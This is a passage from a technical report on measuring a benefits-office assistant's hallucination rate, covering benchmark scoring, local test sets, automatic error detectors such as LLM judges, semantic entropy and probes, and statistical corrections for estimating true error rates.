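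The choice of measure affects how models rank. On the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a three-point penalty for each error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2.

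How large the penalty should be depends on how confident the office wants the system to be before it answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. A system whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect this many points from giving it:

p − k(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. If the office wants the system to answer only when p is above some threshold t, then the expected score at p = t should be exactly zero:

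t − k(1 − t) = 0, so k = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, the penalty AA-Omniscience uses. A threshold of 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. System A scores 70 − 30k and system B scores 60 − 5k, so they tie when the penalty k is 0.4, which corresponds to a threshold of about 29%. A is better only for someone who would want an answer even if it were less than 29% likely to be right.

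The benefits office can work out a penalty from the staff time that answers save or add. Suppose each abstention sends the question to an officer, a right answer saves the officer 10 minutes, and a wrong answer creates 30 minutes of extra work. The penalty is then 3 and the threshold 75%. This counts only the office's time, so the office should set a higher penalty for topics on which a wrong answer could cost a claimant money. The prompt should also state the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, because the system cannot otherwise adjust its answers to the penalty.

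No single score is enough. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score zero on their test, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. The assistant would be useless if it did that. The office should therefore publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that anyone can calculate the score they prefer.

### Building a local test set

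The office's own test should cover the whole assistant, including the handbook search and the instructions the office has written, because a fault in either can make a good model give a wrong answer. The office should take the questions from real requests, such as last year's emails and letters, with personal details removed. If it picks them at random, the mix of easy and hard questions will resemble what claimants send.

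Benchmark builders usually choose questions differently. The part of the FACTS suite that tests recall began with questions that reflected the interests of many users, but kept only those that models found challenging. This helps separate strong models from one another, but it is a poor way to estimate how often an assistant will be wrong in ordinary use. The office can still add questions on rare but serious matters, such as appeals, if it reports those results separately.

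The set also needs questions that the assistant should not answer. A claimant might ask about a grant that doesn't exist, leave out a fact that decides the case, or raise something the handbook doesn't cover. The correct response is to say what is missing or pass the question to an officer. Without such questions, a system that always answers would look better than it is. The office should count answers to questions that have no supported answer separately from refusals to answer questions that the handbook settles. Vectara's prompt makes refusals easy to count by giving models a fixed sentence to use when they cannot summarize a text. The office could do the same.

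Officers then write a reference answer for each question, list the points it must contain and note the handbook passage that supports it. Ambiguous questions need rewriting. Jackson and colleagues started with "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many possible answers, and narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The office has less freedom to rewrite its questions, because claimants do write ambiguous ones, and the reference answer to those might be a request for more information. Each reference answer should also have a date and a handbook version, so that officers know which ones to revise when a rule changes.

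With 800 labelled questions, the office could use 300 to improve the assistant and hold back 500 for the final test. Engineers who see a question the assistant failed will fix the error, but their fix may help with that question and no other. Google and Artificial Analysis also keep some of their questions private. If the engineers study the errors in the held-back set after a test, those questions will no longer be useful for the next test, and the office should replace them.

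One run is not enough because the assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the office runs all 500 questions three times, and the assistant gets 15 questions wrong every time and another 15 wrong once each. It averages 20 errors per run, a rate of 4%, but it has answered 30 different questions wrongly at least once. A single run would probably have missed about 10 of them. Jackson and colleagues found that their overall scores hardly changed across 10 repetitions, but an average over 6,000 questions can stay steady while individual answers change. Repetition also does not make up for a small test set, because the office still learns nothing about questions it never asked.

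When the office changes the model or the instructions, it should compare the old and new versions on the same questions. Suppose the old version gets 20 of the 500 wrong and the new version gets 12 wrong. If both get eight of the same questions wrong, the new version has fixed 12 errors and introduced four. Only these 16 questions help show which version is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. The new version is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than a fall from 20 errors to 12 suggests. An officer should also read the four new errors before release. If all four give claimants the wrong appeal deadline, the old version may be the safer choice.

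### Why the rate in use will differ

A benchmark result shows how a model performed with a particular set of questions, documents, prompt and grader, and an office that adopts the model usually uses different ones.

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones wrong. If a fifth of the test questions are hard, the overall error rate is 4%. If a new benefit raises the share of hard questions to two-fifths, the rate rises to 6%. If the office records test error rates separately for each topic, it can recalculate the overall rate for any mix of questions.

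Vectara's leaderboard shows how much measured error rates can change with new documents and a new prompt. Its old test used 1,000 articles, and a copy of its table from August 2025 at Ecosyste.ms shows a lowest hallucination rate of 0.6%, with several well-known models below 1%. Vectara then switched to longer and more varied articles, about half of them complex, and gave the models more precise instructions. When it retested many of the same models, the rates were much higher, and the lowest was 3.3%. The two tables do not list exactly the same models, and Vectara changed the articles and the prompt together, so the effect of each change is unknown. Both figures come from tests, so the gap between a test and live use could be larger or smaller than this. An organisation that had used the old table to predict errors in long technical documents would still have expected far too few.

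Users' questions also differ from test questions. A claimant may paste in half a letter, get a benefit's name wrong or ask a follow-up question that depends on an earlier answer. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of isolated questions, but *HalluHard* found that a model's hallucination rate varied with the turn's position in the conversation. An early mistake can carry over into later answers. If the assistant allows follow-up questions, the local test set should include whole conversations.

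If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training text, the model may reproduce answers it would not otherwise have known, which makes it look better than it is. Epoch suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions can reveal the problem. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so leaked questions do not seem to have inflated scores on its public questions in general.

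Faulty answer keys usually inflate the measured error rate. If the assistant is wrong on 4% of questions and the key is wrong on a different 2%, the grader will mark correct answers to that 2% as errors and report an error rate of about 6%. Faults in the key matter more as systems improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent errors. Officers should therefore check the key whenever the assistant's answer disagrees with it, and also check a sample of the answers that match.

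Some published results lack the detail an office needs to judge any of this. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical documentation for GPT-6 Astra had "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and did not give the number of questions. Without that number, a reader cannot work out how much of a difference between two models might be due to chance.

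The local test should come closer to the live error rate than any benchmark, but the office can only find out how close by marking a random sample of live answers under the same rule. Suppose the error rate is 4% in the test and 6% in the live sample. If the rates within each topic match the test, a larger share of claimants' questions are on the harder topics. If the rate is higher within a topic, the office should look for something the test did not reproduce, such as follow-up questions or a handbook page that has changed since the officers wrote the labels.

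## Detecting errors automatically in live use

Officers can mark only a sample of live answers, usually after the claimants have read them. To stop wrong answers before they go out, software has to check every draft without a reference answer, because nobody has written one for a new question. Several kinds of detector can do this. Most give each draft a score, and the office holds every draft that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also holds more correct answers, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

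### What a flag is worth

In the invented office, the judge flags 640 of the 800 wrong answers and 960 of the 19,200 right ones. Only 40% of its 1,600 flags are real errors, even though it passes 95% of right answers. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so 5% of the right answers is a bigger number than 80% of the wrong ones. If c is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and e the error rate, then

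share of flags that are real errors = c × e / (c × e + f × (1 − e))

Engineers call this share precision. It falls as errors become rarer, even if the judge stays exactly as good as it was:

| Error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are real errors | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,280 | 920 | 58% | 320 |
| 4% | 640 | 960 | 40% | 160 |
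| 2% | 320 | 980 | 25% | 80 |
| 1% | 160 | 990 | 14% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 80 | 995 | 7% | 20 |

If the office improves the assistant until only 1% of drafts are wrong, six out of seven flags will be false alarms. Errors will have fallen by three-quarters, but the number of drafts flagged for review will have fallen by only 28%, from 1,600 to 1,150. To keep precision at 40%, the office would have to cut the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.2%.

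The same arithmetic makes research results look better than live ones. Many test sets contain as many wrong answers as right ones, and on such a set the office's judge would have a precision of 94%. Researchers often avoid this problem by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but it covers every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms for an office to review. An office choosing a detector therefore needs catch rates at specific false-alarm rates. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the bank BNY, reports these alongside the AUROC, for false-alarm rates of 1% to 15%.

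### Fixed checks

The cheapest detector to run is an ordinary program that applies a fixed rule. One such program could check citations by extracting the paragraph number from the draft and looking it up in the current handbook. Another could check figures by searching the passages that the assistant received for every number, date and sum of money in the draft. This would catch the draft that gives claimants 60 days to appeal when the handbook gives 30. A third could compare statements such as "I have sent your form to the appeals team" with the system's log.

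These checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time, but they catch only the errors their programmer anticipated. The figure check passes a draft that gives the handbook's figure of 30 days for the wrong benefit, and it wrongly flags "two weeks" where the handbook has "14 days". The citation check can confirm that the cited paragraph exists, but not that it supports the sentence.

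A fixed rule is more dependable than a language model's opinion when the rule can settle the matter. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had language models revise their own answers after feedback from different checkers. In one experiment, the answers had to meet requirements that a program can verify, such as a length or a format. The initial answers met 84% of the requirements. This rose to 90% after feedback from the program and to 88% after feedback from an LLM judge that had the instructions.

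### Comparing an answer with its source

Detecting most errors requires a check that considers meaning. One method that takes little computing power converts the answer and the source into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. It works badly on plausible errors, because a wrong answer can be very similar to the source, as "You have 60 days to appeal" is to "You have 30 days to appeal". *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 0% for such methods on one dataset and 100% on another, where 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings of the source or plausible inferences from it.

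An entailment model applies a stricter test by estimating the probability that a statement follows from a passage. The office would run it on each sentence of a draft and flag the draft if any sentence lacked support. These models are much smaller than a chatbot, so they cost little to run, but they can give wrong answers with high confidence. Kumar and colleagues tested one on RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers, based on retrieved passages, in which people have marked the errors. Simple comparisons found 64% of the errors. The median score was 0.986 for claims that contained an error and 0.995 for claims that did not, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them.

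Results improved when the model's scores were combined in a graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it. This method detected 93% of the marked errors, about as many as an LLM judge with the same passages, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it still averaged 5.6 false alarms per correct answer, so an office that held every flagged draft would probably hold nearly all of them. It also failed on summaries, which reword their source, flagging 96% of the hallucinated ones and 92% of the correct ones. An entailment check would therefore suit an assistant that stays close to the handbook's wording better than one that puts the rules into plain English.

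Software can also split a draft into single claims, as FActScore does in tests, and use an entailment model or an LLM judge to check each one against the handbook. This shows a reviewer which claims are in doubt. Each check can use only part of the source. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms.

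With 10 claims per answer, the office would need 200,000 lookups a week. If the checker rejects 1% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 9.6% of fully correct answers (1 − 0.99¹⁰). To flag no more than 5% of them, it would have to reject at most one true claim in 200. Lookups also miss omissions, and they pass any false claim that an outdated handbook supports.

### What an LLM judge needs to receive

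An LLM judge is the most flexible detector, because the office can give it the whole written rule, including the lists of required points, and it handles rewording better than an entailment model. How well it works depends heavily on what else the office gives it.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found did not settle the question. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one of the passages gave a price range per square foot.

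The researchers had three AI judges assess 1,100 claims, with and without the source document, that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed, so chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored lower without the document than Gemini did with it.

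The invented office's judge would score 0.875 on this measure, so the example is optimistic. Even with the document, the judging in this test wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims. With that false alarm rate and the same 80% catch rate, the office would get 2,880 false alarms a week, and only 18% of its flags would be real errors.

Extra reference material can make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a news article together with a correct human-written summary, it wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences in other summaries, up from 31% with the article alone. They think the judge treated sentences as unsupported when the human-written summary left them out. On questions with a single right answer, adding the reference answer helped. An officer's model answer might therefore help a judge grade answers to "How long do I have to appeal?" but mislead it on an open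 question about hardship payments.

The judge also needs the right source. Giving it a source from a different question raised the number of false complaints per correct answer from 12.4 to 20.9. If the benefits office's handbook search returns the wrong page and the assistant answers faithfully from it, a judge that has only that page will probably pass the answer. The office can reduce this risk by running a separate search for the judge.

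Some systems send the judge's feedback to the model, which rewrites the answer without human involvement. This can make answers worse. In the experiment with verifiable requirements, feedback from a judge that had only the answer cut the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while telling the model to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. In a smaller run, the share fell nearly as much when the judge had the user's request but not the requirements. Before the office connects its judge to automatic rewriting, it should ensure that the judge receives the assistant's own instructions as well as the handbook passages.

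These findings come from a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions its researchers derived from their theory failed. In much of the RAGTruth work, a language model decided whether an error reported by the judge matched a marked error. Under a stricter matching rule, having the source no longer helped the judge find more errors. The test with 1,100 claims is stronger evidence because it compares verdicts directly with human labels.

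### Stress-testing the judge

An office can test a judge by altering answers whose correct verdict it already knows. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some of its alterations, such as rewriting a good response so that it breaks the rule, should change the verdict. Alterations such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or lengthening a response without changing its content should leave the verdict the same. The software also submits exact copies to measure how much the verdict varies by chance.

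The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges on average gave the expected score to between 35% and 53% of the essays with altered layouts. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges more than changes in wording do. But the judges gave the expected score to only 38% of exact copies, so layout probably explains little of their trouble with essays. They were more consistent on a benchmark about dangerous requests, which needs only a yes-or-no verdict, and scored 83% on exact copies. But when the software rewrote those responses to reverse the correct verdict, the judges got the new verdict right only half the time. That failure is more worrying for an office because it resembles a judge passing a wrong answer.

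Another test used records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 81% of the records correctly, but they made different errors. Claude missed five of the 16 records with planted violations and wrongly flagged one of the 16 sound ones, while Gemini missed two and wrongly flagged four. Comparing only their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

Each benchmark had only 10 to 16 items, so a single item can move a judge's score by several points, and none of the tasks was about hallucination. The figures are too rough to choose a judge by, but the method is easy to copy. An officer could take 50 correct answers, change "30 days" to "60 days" in some, delete the closing date from others, and count how many of the altered answers the judge flags. The officer could then change only the layout of the original 50 and count the false alarms. Planted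 errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the result may overstate the share of errors the judge would catch in live use.

### A judge in a working product

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on code review comments written by an AI tool at the software company Atlassian. The study is Atlassian's own, written by its staff with university researchers. The judge receives the changed code and the comment, and grades how well the code supports the comment. Researchers labelled 143 comments by hand and found 32 hallucinated. The best version of the judge used Gemini 3 with a prompt that made it argue for and against each comment. Its precision and catch rate were both 0.85, as was their harmonic mean, the F1 score.

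That figure is probably an average, because catching 27 of 32 hallucinated comments would give a rate of 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. Taken at face value, it implies a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If the judge kept those rates in the benefits office, where 4% of drafts are wrong instead of 22%, its precision would drop from 85% to about 45%.

The paper's summary reports an F1 score of 0.85 and an average cost of $0.009 per comment, but that cost is for a simpler prompt that scored 0.82. The prompt that scored 0.85 cost about $0.005 more per comment. For 20,000 drafts a week, the simpler prompt would cost roughly $180 and the better one $280, or more if the handbook passages are longer than the code.

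Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also report that 67% of the judge's assessments matched developers' preferences. This figure is the average of two measures, based on 557 comments that developers had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down: 69% of the comments the judge passed had a thumbs-up, and the judge passed 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. But about 66% of all the rated comments had a thumbs-up, so developers were only slightly more likely to like a comment if the judge had passed it. The published figures also imply that developers liked about 62% of the comments the judge flagged. The 67% is therefore weak evidence that the judge finds hallucinations, although it doesn't show that the judge fails to find them, because developers can like a comment that is wrong or dislike one that is right.

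### Agreement between repeated answers

When there is no source to compare an answer with, software can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. A model usually repeats a fact it has learned, whereas its guesses tend to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a widely used measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

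The software first generates about ten answers, with the temperature set above zero so that they can differ. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. "You have 30 days to appeal" and "The appeal deadline is 30 days" therefore count as one answer despite their different wording. Finally, it takes p, the share of the answers in each cluster, and computes the semantic entropy:

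H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose seven answers give a deadline of 30 days, two give 60 and one gives 14. The entropy is H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten answers had different meanings, H would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten meant the same thing, there would be one cluster with p = 1, and H would be 0 because ln 1 = 0. The office would flag a draft when H exceeded a threshold.

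Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models that are now old. The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that measured variation in wording instead of meaning. Clustering caused some mistakes. For example, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the software counted these as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty.

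The method takes a lot of computation. Ten answers to each question would mean generating 200,000 a week, and the software must also compare the answers within each set of ten. Long answers need more steps. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just as ten identical right ones do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and does not help when a model is systematically wrong. An assistant that works from documents is especially exposed to systematic errors, because every run can start from the same faulty page. If the benefits handbook still lists last year's savings limit, the assistant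 will probably copy it all ten times.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of errors.

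Pawar and colleagues found similar results on a newer model, GPT-5.4, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 on seven small datasets. Across the models they tested, 39% to 99% of hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset, produced a single cluster and therefore an entropy of 0. This may be partly because they grouped answers by similarity instead of mutual entailment, which could put paragraphs that differ in one figure into the same cluster. On summaries of financial texts, a variant that used the degrees of similarity directly instead of sorting answers into clusters raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75, so the clusters had evidently hidden some disagreement between answers.

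A model's token probabilities can also help detect errors. Pawar and colleagues found that a score based on them often separated right from wrong answers when all ten samples agreed. This score, too, missed many errors that the model made confidently, and some providers return few or no probabilities.

Papers in this area define confabulation differently, so readers may need to check each paper's definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also finds that errors that persist when the prompt changes are harder to detect and correct, but it calls these errors confabulations, the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage.

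### Probes of the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Engineers train it on the activations from answers that people have labelled right or wrong. Once trained, a probe is quick to run. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that an established probe called SAPLMA added about a tenth of a second per answer, while a method based on repeated answers needed ten more runs of the model.

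The main obstacle for an office is that companies selling models over the internet generally do not provide the activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes running the finished text through a second, openly available model and applying the probe to that model's activations instead. Engineers must then fit a new probe whenever they replace the second model. The paper also warns that its way of pooling results makes its headline figures look too favourable.

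Published scores for probes need particular care. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on open models and found that four of their six datasets placed the correct and the hallucinated answer together in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers scored an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. A probe with a similar score on that dataset may have learned only how the test was built.

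The results differed between the two datasets without this flaw. On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, SAPLMA and a new probe by Hussain and Kantarcioglu both reached about 0.91. An automatic judge had labelled that dataset, so the probes may partly have learned to predict the judge's labels. On RAGTruth, which people labelled, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than chance. RAGTruth is also much closer to the benefits assistant's work, because its answers come from retrieved passages.

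It is also unclear how well a probe works on material unlike its training examples. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random results for probes tested on a different dataset, even one with similar questions. Tan and colleagues had more success with probes trained on one set of short factual questions and tested on another. These probes scored 0.86 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors, where they did much better than semantic entropy. Both datasets consist of short questions with short answers, which may explain the difference. An office that runs its own model should test a probe on its own labelled answers, and test it again when claimants begin asking about a new benefit.

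*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The results depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers, so they give no reason to expect one detector to perform best everywhere. Access to activations raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably make detectors more accurate. Gathering the evidence, for example by generating repeated answers, often took more resources than the detection itself.

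### Whether the judge shares the system's blind spots

If the judge and the assistant come from the same model family, they may have learned the same falsehoods. The judge would then pass the errors that the assistant repeats most confidently.

The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time and gave them to Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another company. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This suggests that a second model can catch many repeated errors, but the researchers give no matching figure for a second Qwen model, so the result does not show how much using a different model family helped.

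A further experiment used probes on a second model to check answers from a small Qwen model. That model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated errors. Adding a probe on a large Llama model raised this to 0.879, and the best result with a large Qwen model was 0.869. With small second models, the figures were 0.845 for Llama and 0.836 for Qwen. Using Llama instead of Qwen added about 0.01 at either size, while using a larger model added more than 0.03 in either family. These results come from one dataset and concern probes, not LLM judges that give written verdicts. They support choosing a strong judge from another family if the cost is similar, but do not show that a judge from the same family is useless.

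Judges from different model families can still all fail if they lack the same information. Kumar and colleagues repeated their rewriting experiments with a Claude judge instead of a Gemini one, and feedback from a judge without the necessary material again made the answers worse. In the benefits office, changing models will not help if the assistant and the judge both rely on the same outdated page.

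A second judge helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose the office adds one with the same catch and false-alarm rates and holds a draft if either judge flags it. If their mistakes are independent, the second judge will catch 128 of the 160 errors the first missed, leaving 32. It will also flag 912 more right answers, so the reviewers will have 2,640 drafts to read, of which only 29% will be wrong. If the two judges share most of their blind spots, the second might catch only 20 of the 160, and 140 wrong answers would still reach claimants.

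The office can test whether the two judges' mistakes are independent by giving both judges 100 answers that officers have already marked wrong. If each judge misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they both miss the same 15, the office should read those answers and look for a cause that a different kind of check could address, such as a handbook page that needs correcting or a required point missing from the judge's instructions.

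## Estimating the true error rate

The invented office's judge flags 8% of drafts, but only 4% of all drafts are wrong. The office can see only the flag rate, so officers have to label some drafts by hand to estimate the error rate. The precision of that estimate depends on which drafts they label and how they combine their verdicts with the judge's.

### Correcting the flag rate

With e again as the error rate, c as the catch rate and f as the false-alarm rate,

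flag rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

For the office this is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96, or 8%. Solving for e gives

e = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)

The office's figures give (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges.

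Without the correction, the flag rate equals the error rate only when the judge's misses and false alarms are equal in number, which for this judge occurs when 20% of answers are wrong. Below 20% the flag rate is too high, and above 20% it is too low. The flag rate also understates changes. If the error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the flag rate would rise only from 8% to 11%.

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 6% instead of 5%, the same 8% of flags implies an error rate of 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%, rather than 4%. A one-point mistake in the catch rate matters much less, since a catch rate of 79% still gives about 4.1%. The false-alarm rate has more effect because it applies to the right answers, which far outnumber the wrong ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and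 colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which uses a language model to estimate how often users see banned content. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the model wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its detections are false. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level. The benefits office always needs the correction because its false-alarm rate is more than half of its flag rate.

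The formula can produce a negative error rate. In a week with 4.5% of drafts flagged, it gives −0.7%, which Lee and colleagues' procedure would set to zero. A negative result usually means the estimated false-alarm rate is too high for that week.

Most papers on LLM judges count a right answer as the positive case, so their symbols need translating:

| The office's quantity | Symbol in the papers | Value |
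|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right (1 − e) | θ | 96% |
| Share of answers the judge passes (1 − flag rate) | p | 92% |
| Share of right answers the judge passes (1 − f) | q₁, sensitivity | 95% |
| Catch rate (c) | q₀, specificity | 80% |
| Catch rate minus false-alarm rate (c − f) | J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 | 0.75 |

In these symbols, the correction is θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). It gives 0.72 / 0.75, or 96% right, the same answer as before. Dobi and colleagues count a violation as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is the office's catch rate.

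### How precise 500 human labels are

A real office has to estimate its judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both the officers and the judge have graded. Because these estimates come from a sample, each has a margin of error. If the office repeated the exercise many times, a 95% margin would include the true rate in about 95% of the repeats.

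Suppose the officers have time to label 500 answers and the judge has graded all 20,000. The office can use the labels in four ways:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain random sample, ignoring the judge | ±1.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with 100 wrong and 400 right answers | ±2.8 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | ±1.5 |

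Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. The plain sample's margin is

1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / m)

where m is the number of labels. With e = 0.04 and m = 500 this is 1.7 points. The other margins are also 1.96 times the square root of a variance, so the comparison comes down to the variances.

For Rogan-Gladen, the variance that Lee and colleagues give becomes, in the office's terms,

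[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/m_right + e² c(1 − c)/m_wrong] / (c − f)²

Here s is the flag rate, n is the number of judged drafts (20,000), and m_right and m_wrong are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets reflect uncertainty about the flag rate, the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. The middle term makes up about 95% of the total. The judge will raise about 20 false alarms in 400 right answers, but chance could easily make it 15 or 25, which would move the estimate by more than a percentage point either way. Dividing by (c − f)² enlarges all three terms, and does so enormously as the judge gets closer to guessing.

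The margin also depends on how the labels are split between wrong and right answers. With 250 of each, it widens to ±3.5 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set, perhaps 10 answers of each kind, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels. For this judge, their rule would assign about 74 labels to wrong answers and 426 to right ones, for a margin of ±2.7 points.

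Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, does not estimate the catch rate or false-alarm rate at all. It takes the flag rate for all drafts and subtracts the gap between the judge and the officers in a random sample:

estimate = flag rate of all drafts − (flag rate in sample − error rate in sample)

Suppose the 500 sampled answers happen to include 50 that the judge flagged, and officers find 24 of the 500 wrong. The sample's flag rate is 10% and its error rate is 4.8%, a gap of 5.2 points. Subtracting that gap from 8% gives an estimate of 2.8%.

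Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance for this method that translates to

s(1 − s)/n + [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f − (s − e)²] / m

The expression e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f is the share of answers on which the judge and the officers disagree. For the office it is 5.6% (0.8% misses and 4.8% false alarms). That is more than the 4% of answers that are wrong, so using the judge's verdicts adds more noise than it removes. With the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate f would have to be below about 3% for basic PPI to give a more precise estimate than the plain sample.

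The tuned version, PPI++, solves this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = error rate in sample + λ × (flag rate of all drafts − flag rate in sample)

When λ is 1 this is basic PPI, and when λ is 0 it is the plain sample. The variance is

e(1 − e)/m − 2λe(c − s)/m + λ²s(1 − s)(1/n + 1/m)

and the value of λ that makes it smallest is

λ = n/(n + m) × e(1 − e)(c − f) / (s(1 − s))

For the office, λ is about 0.38. About 40% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 0.9% of unflagged ones, so each extra flagged answer in a sample should add about 0.39 of an error. λ is slightly lower because the flag rate of the 20,000 is itself estimated from a sample. Basic PPI subtracts a whole error for each extra flag. In the example above, the sample's flag rate was two points too high, so PPI++ lowers the officers' 4.8% by 0.38 × 2 points, which gives 4.0%.

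The office must estimate λ from its labels, so in small samples the gain will be less dependable than the formula suggests. All four margins also assume that officers' labels are correct. If officers catch only 90% of errors and wrongly mark 1% of correct answers as errors, the estimate from the plain sample will settle at 4.6% however many answers they read.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If a judge has graded an unlimited number of answers and is 90% accurate on both right and wrong ones, the correction helps only when between 17% and 83% of answers are wrong. At 95% accuracy, the lower limit is still about 6%. Below about 85% accuracy, the correction never helps. The researchers tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None was accurate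 enough for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

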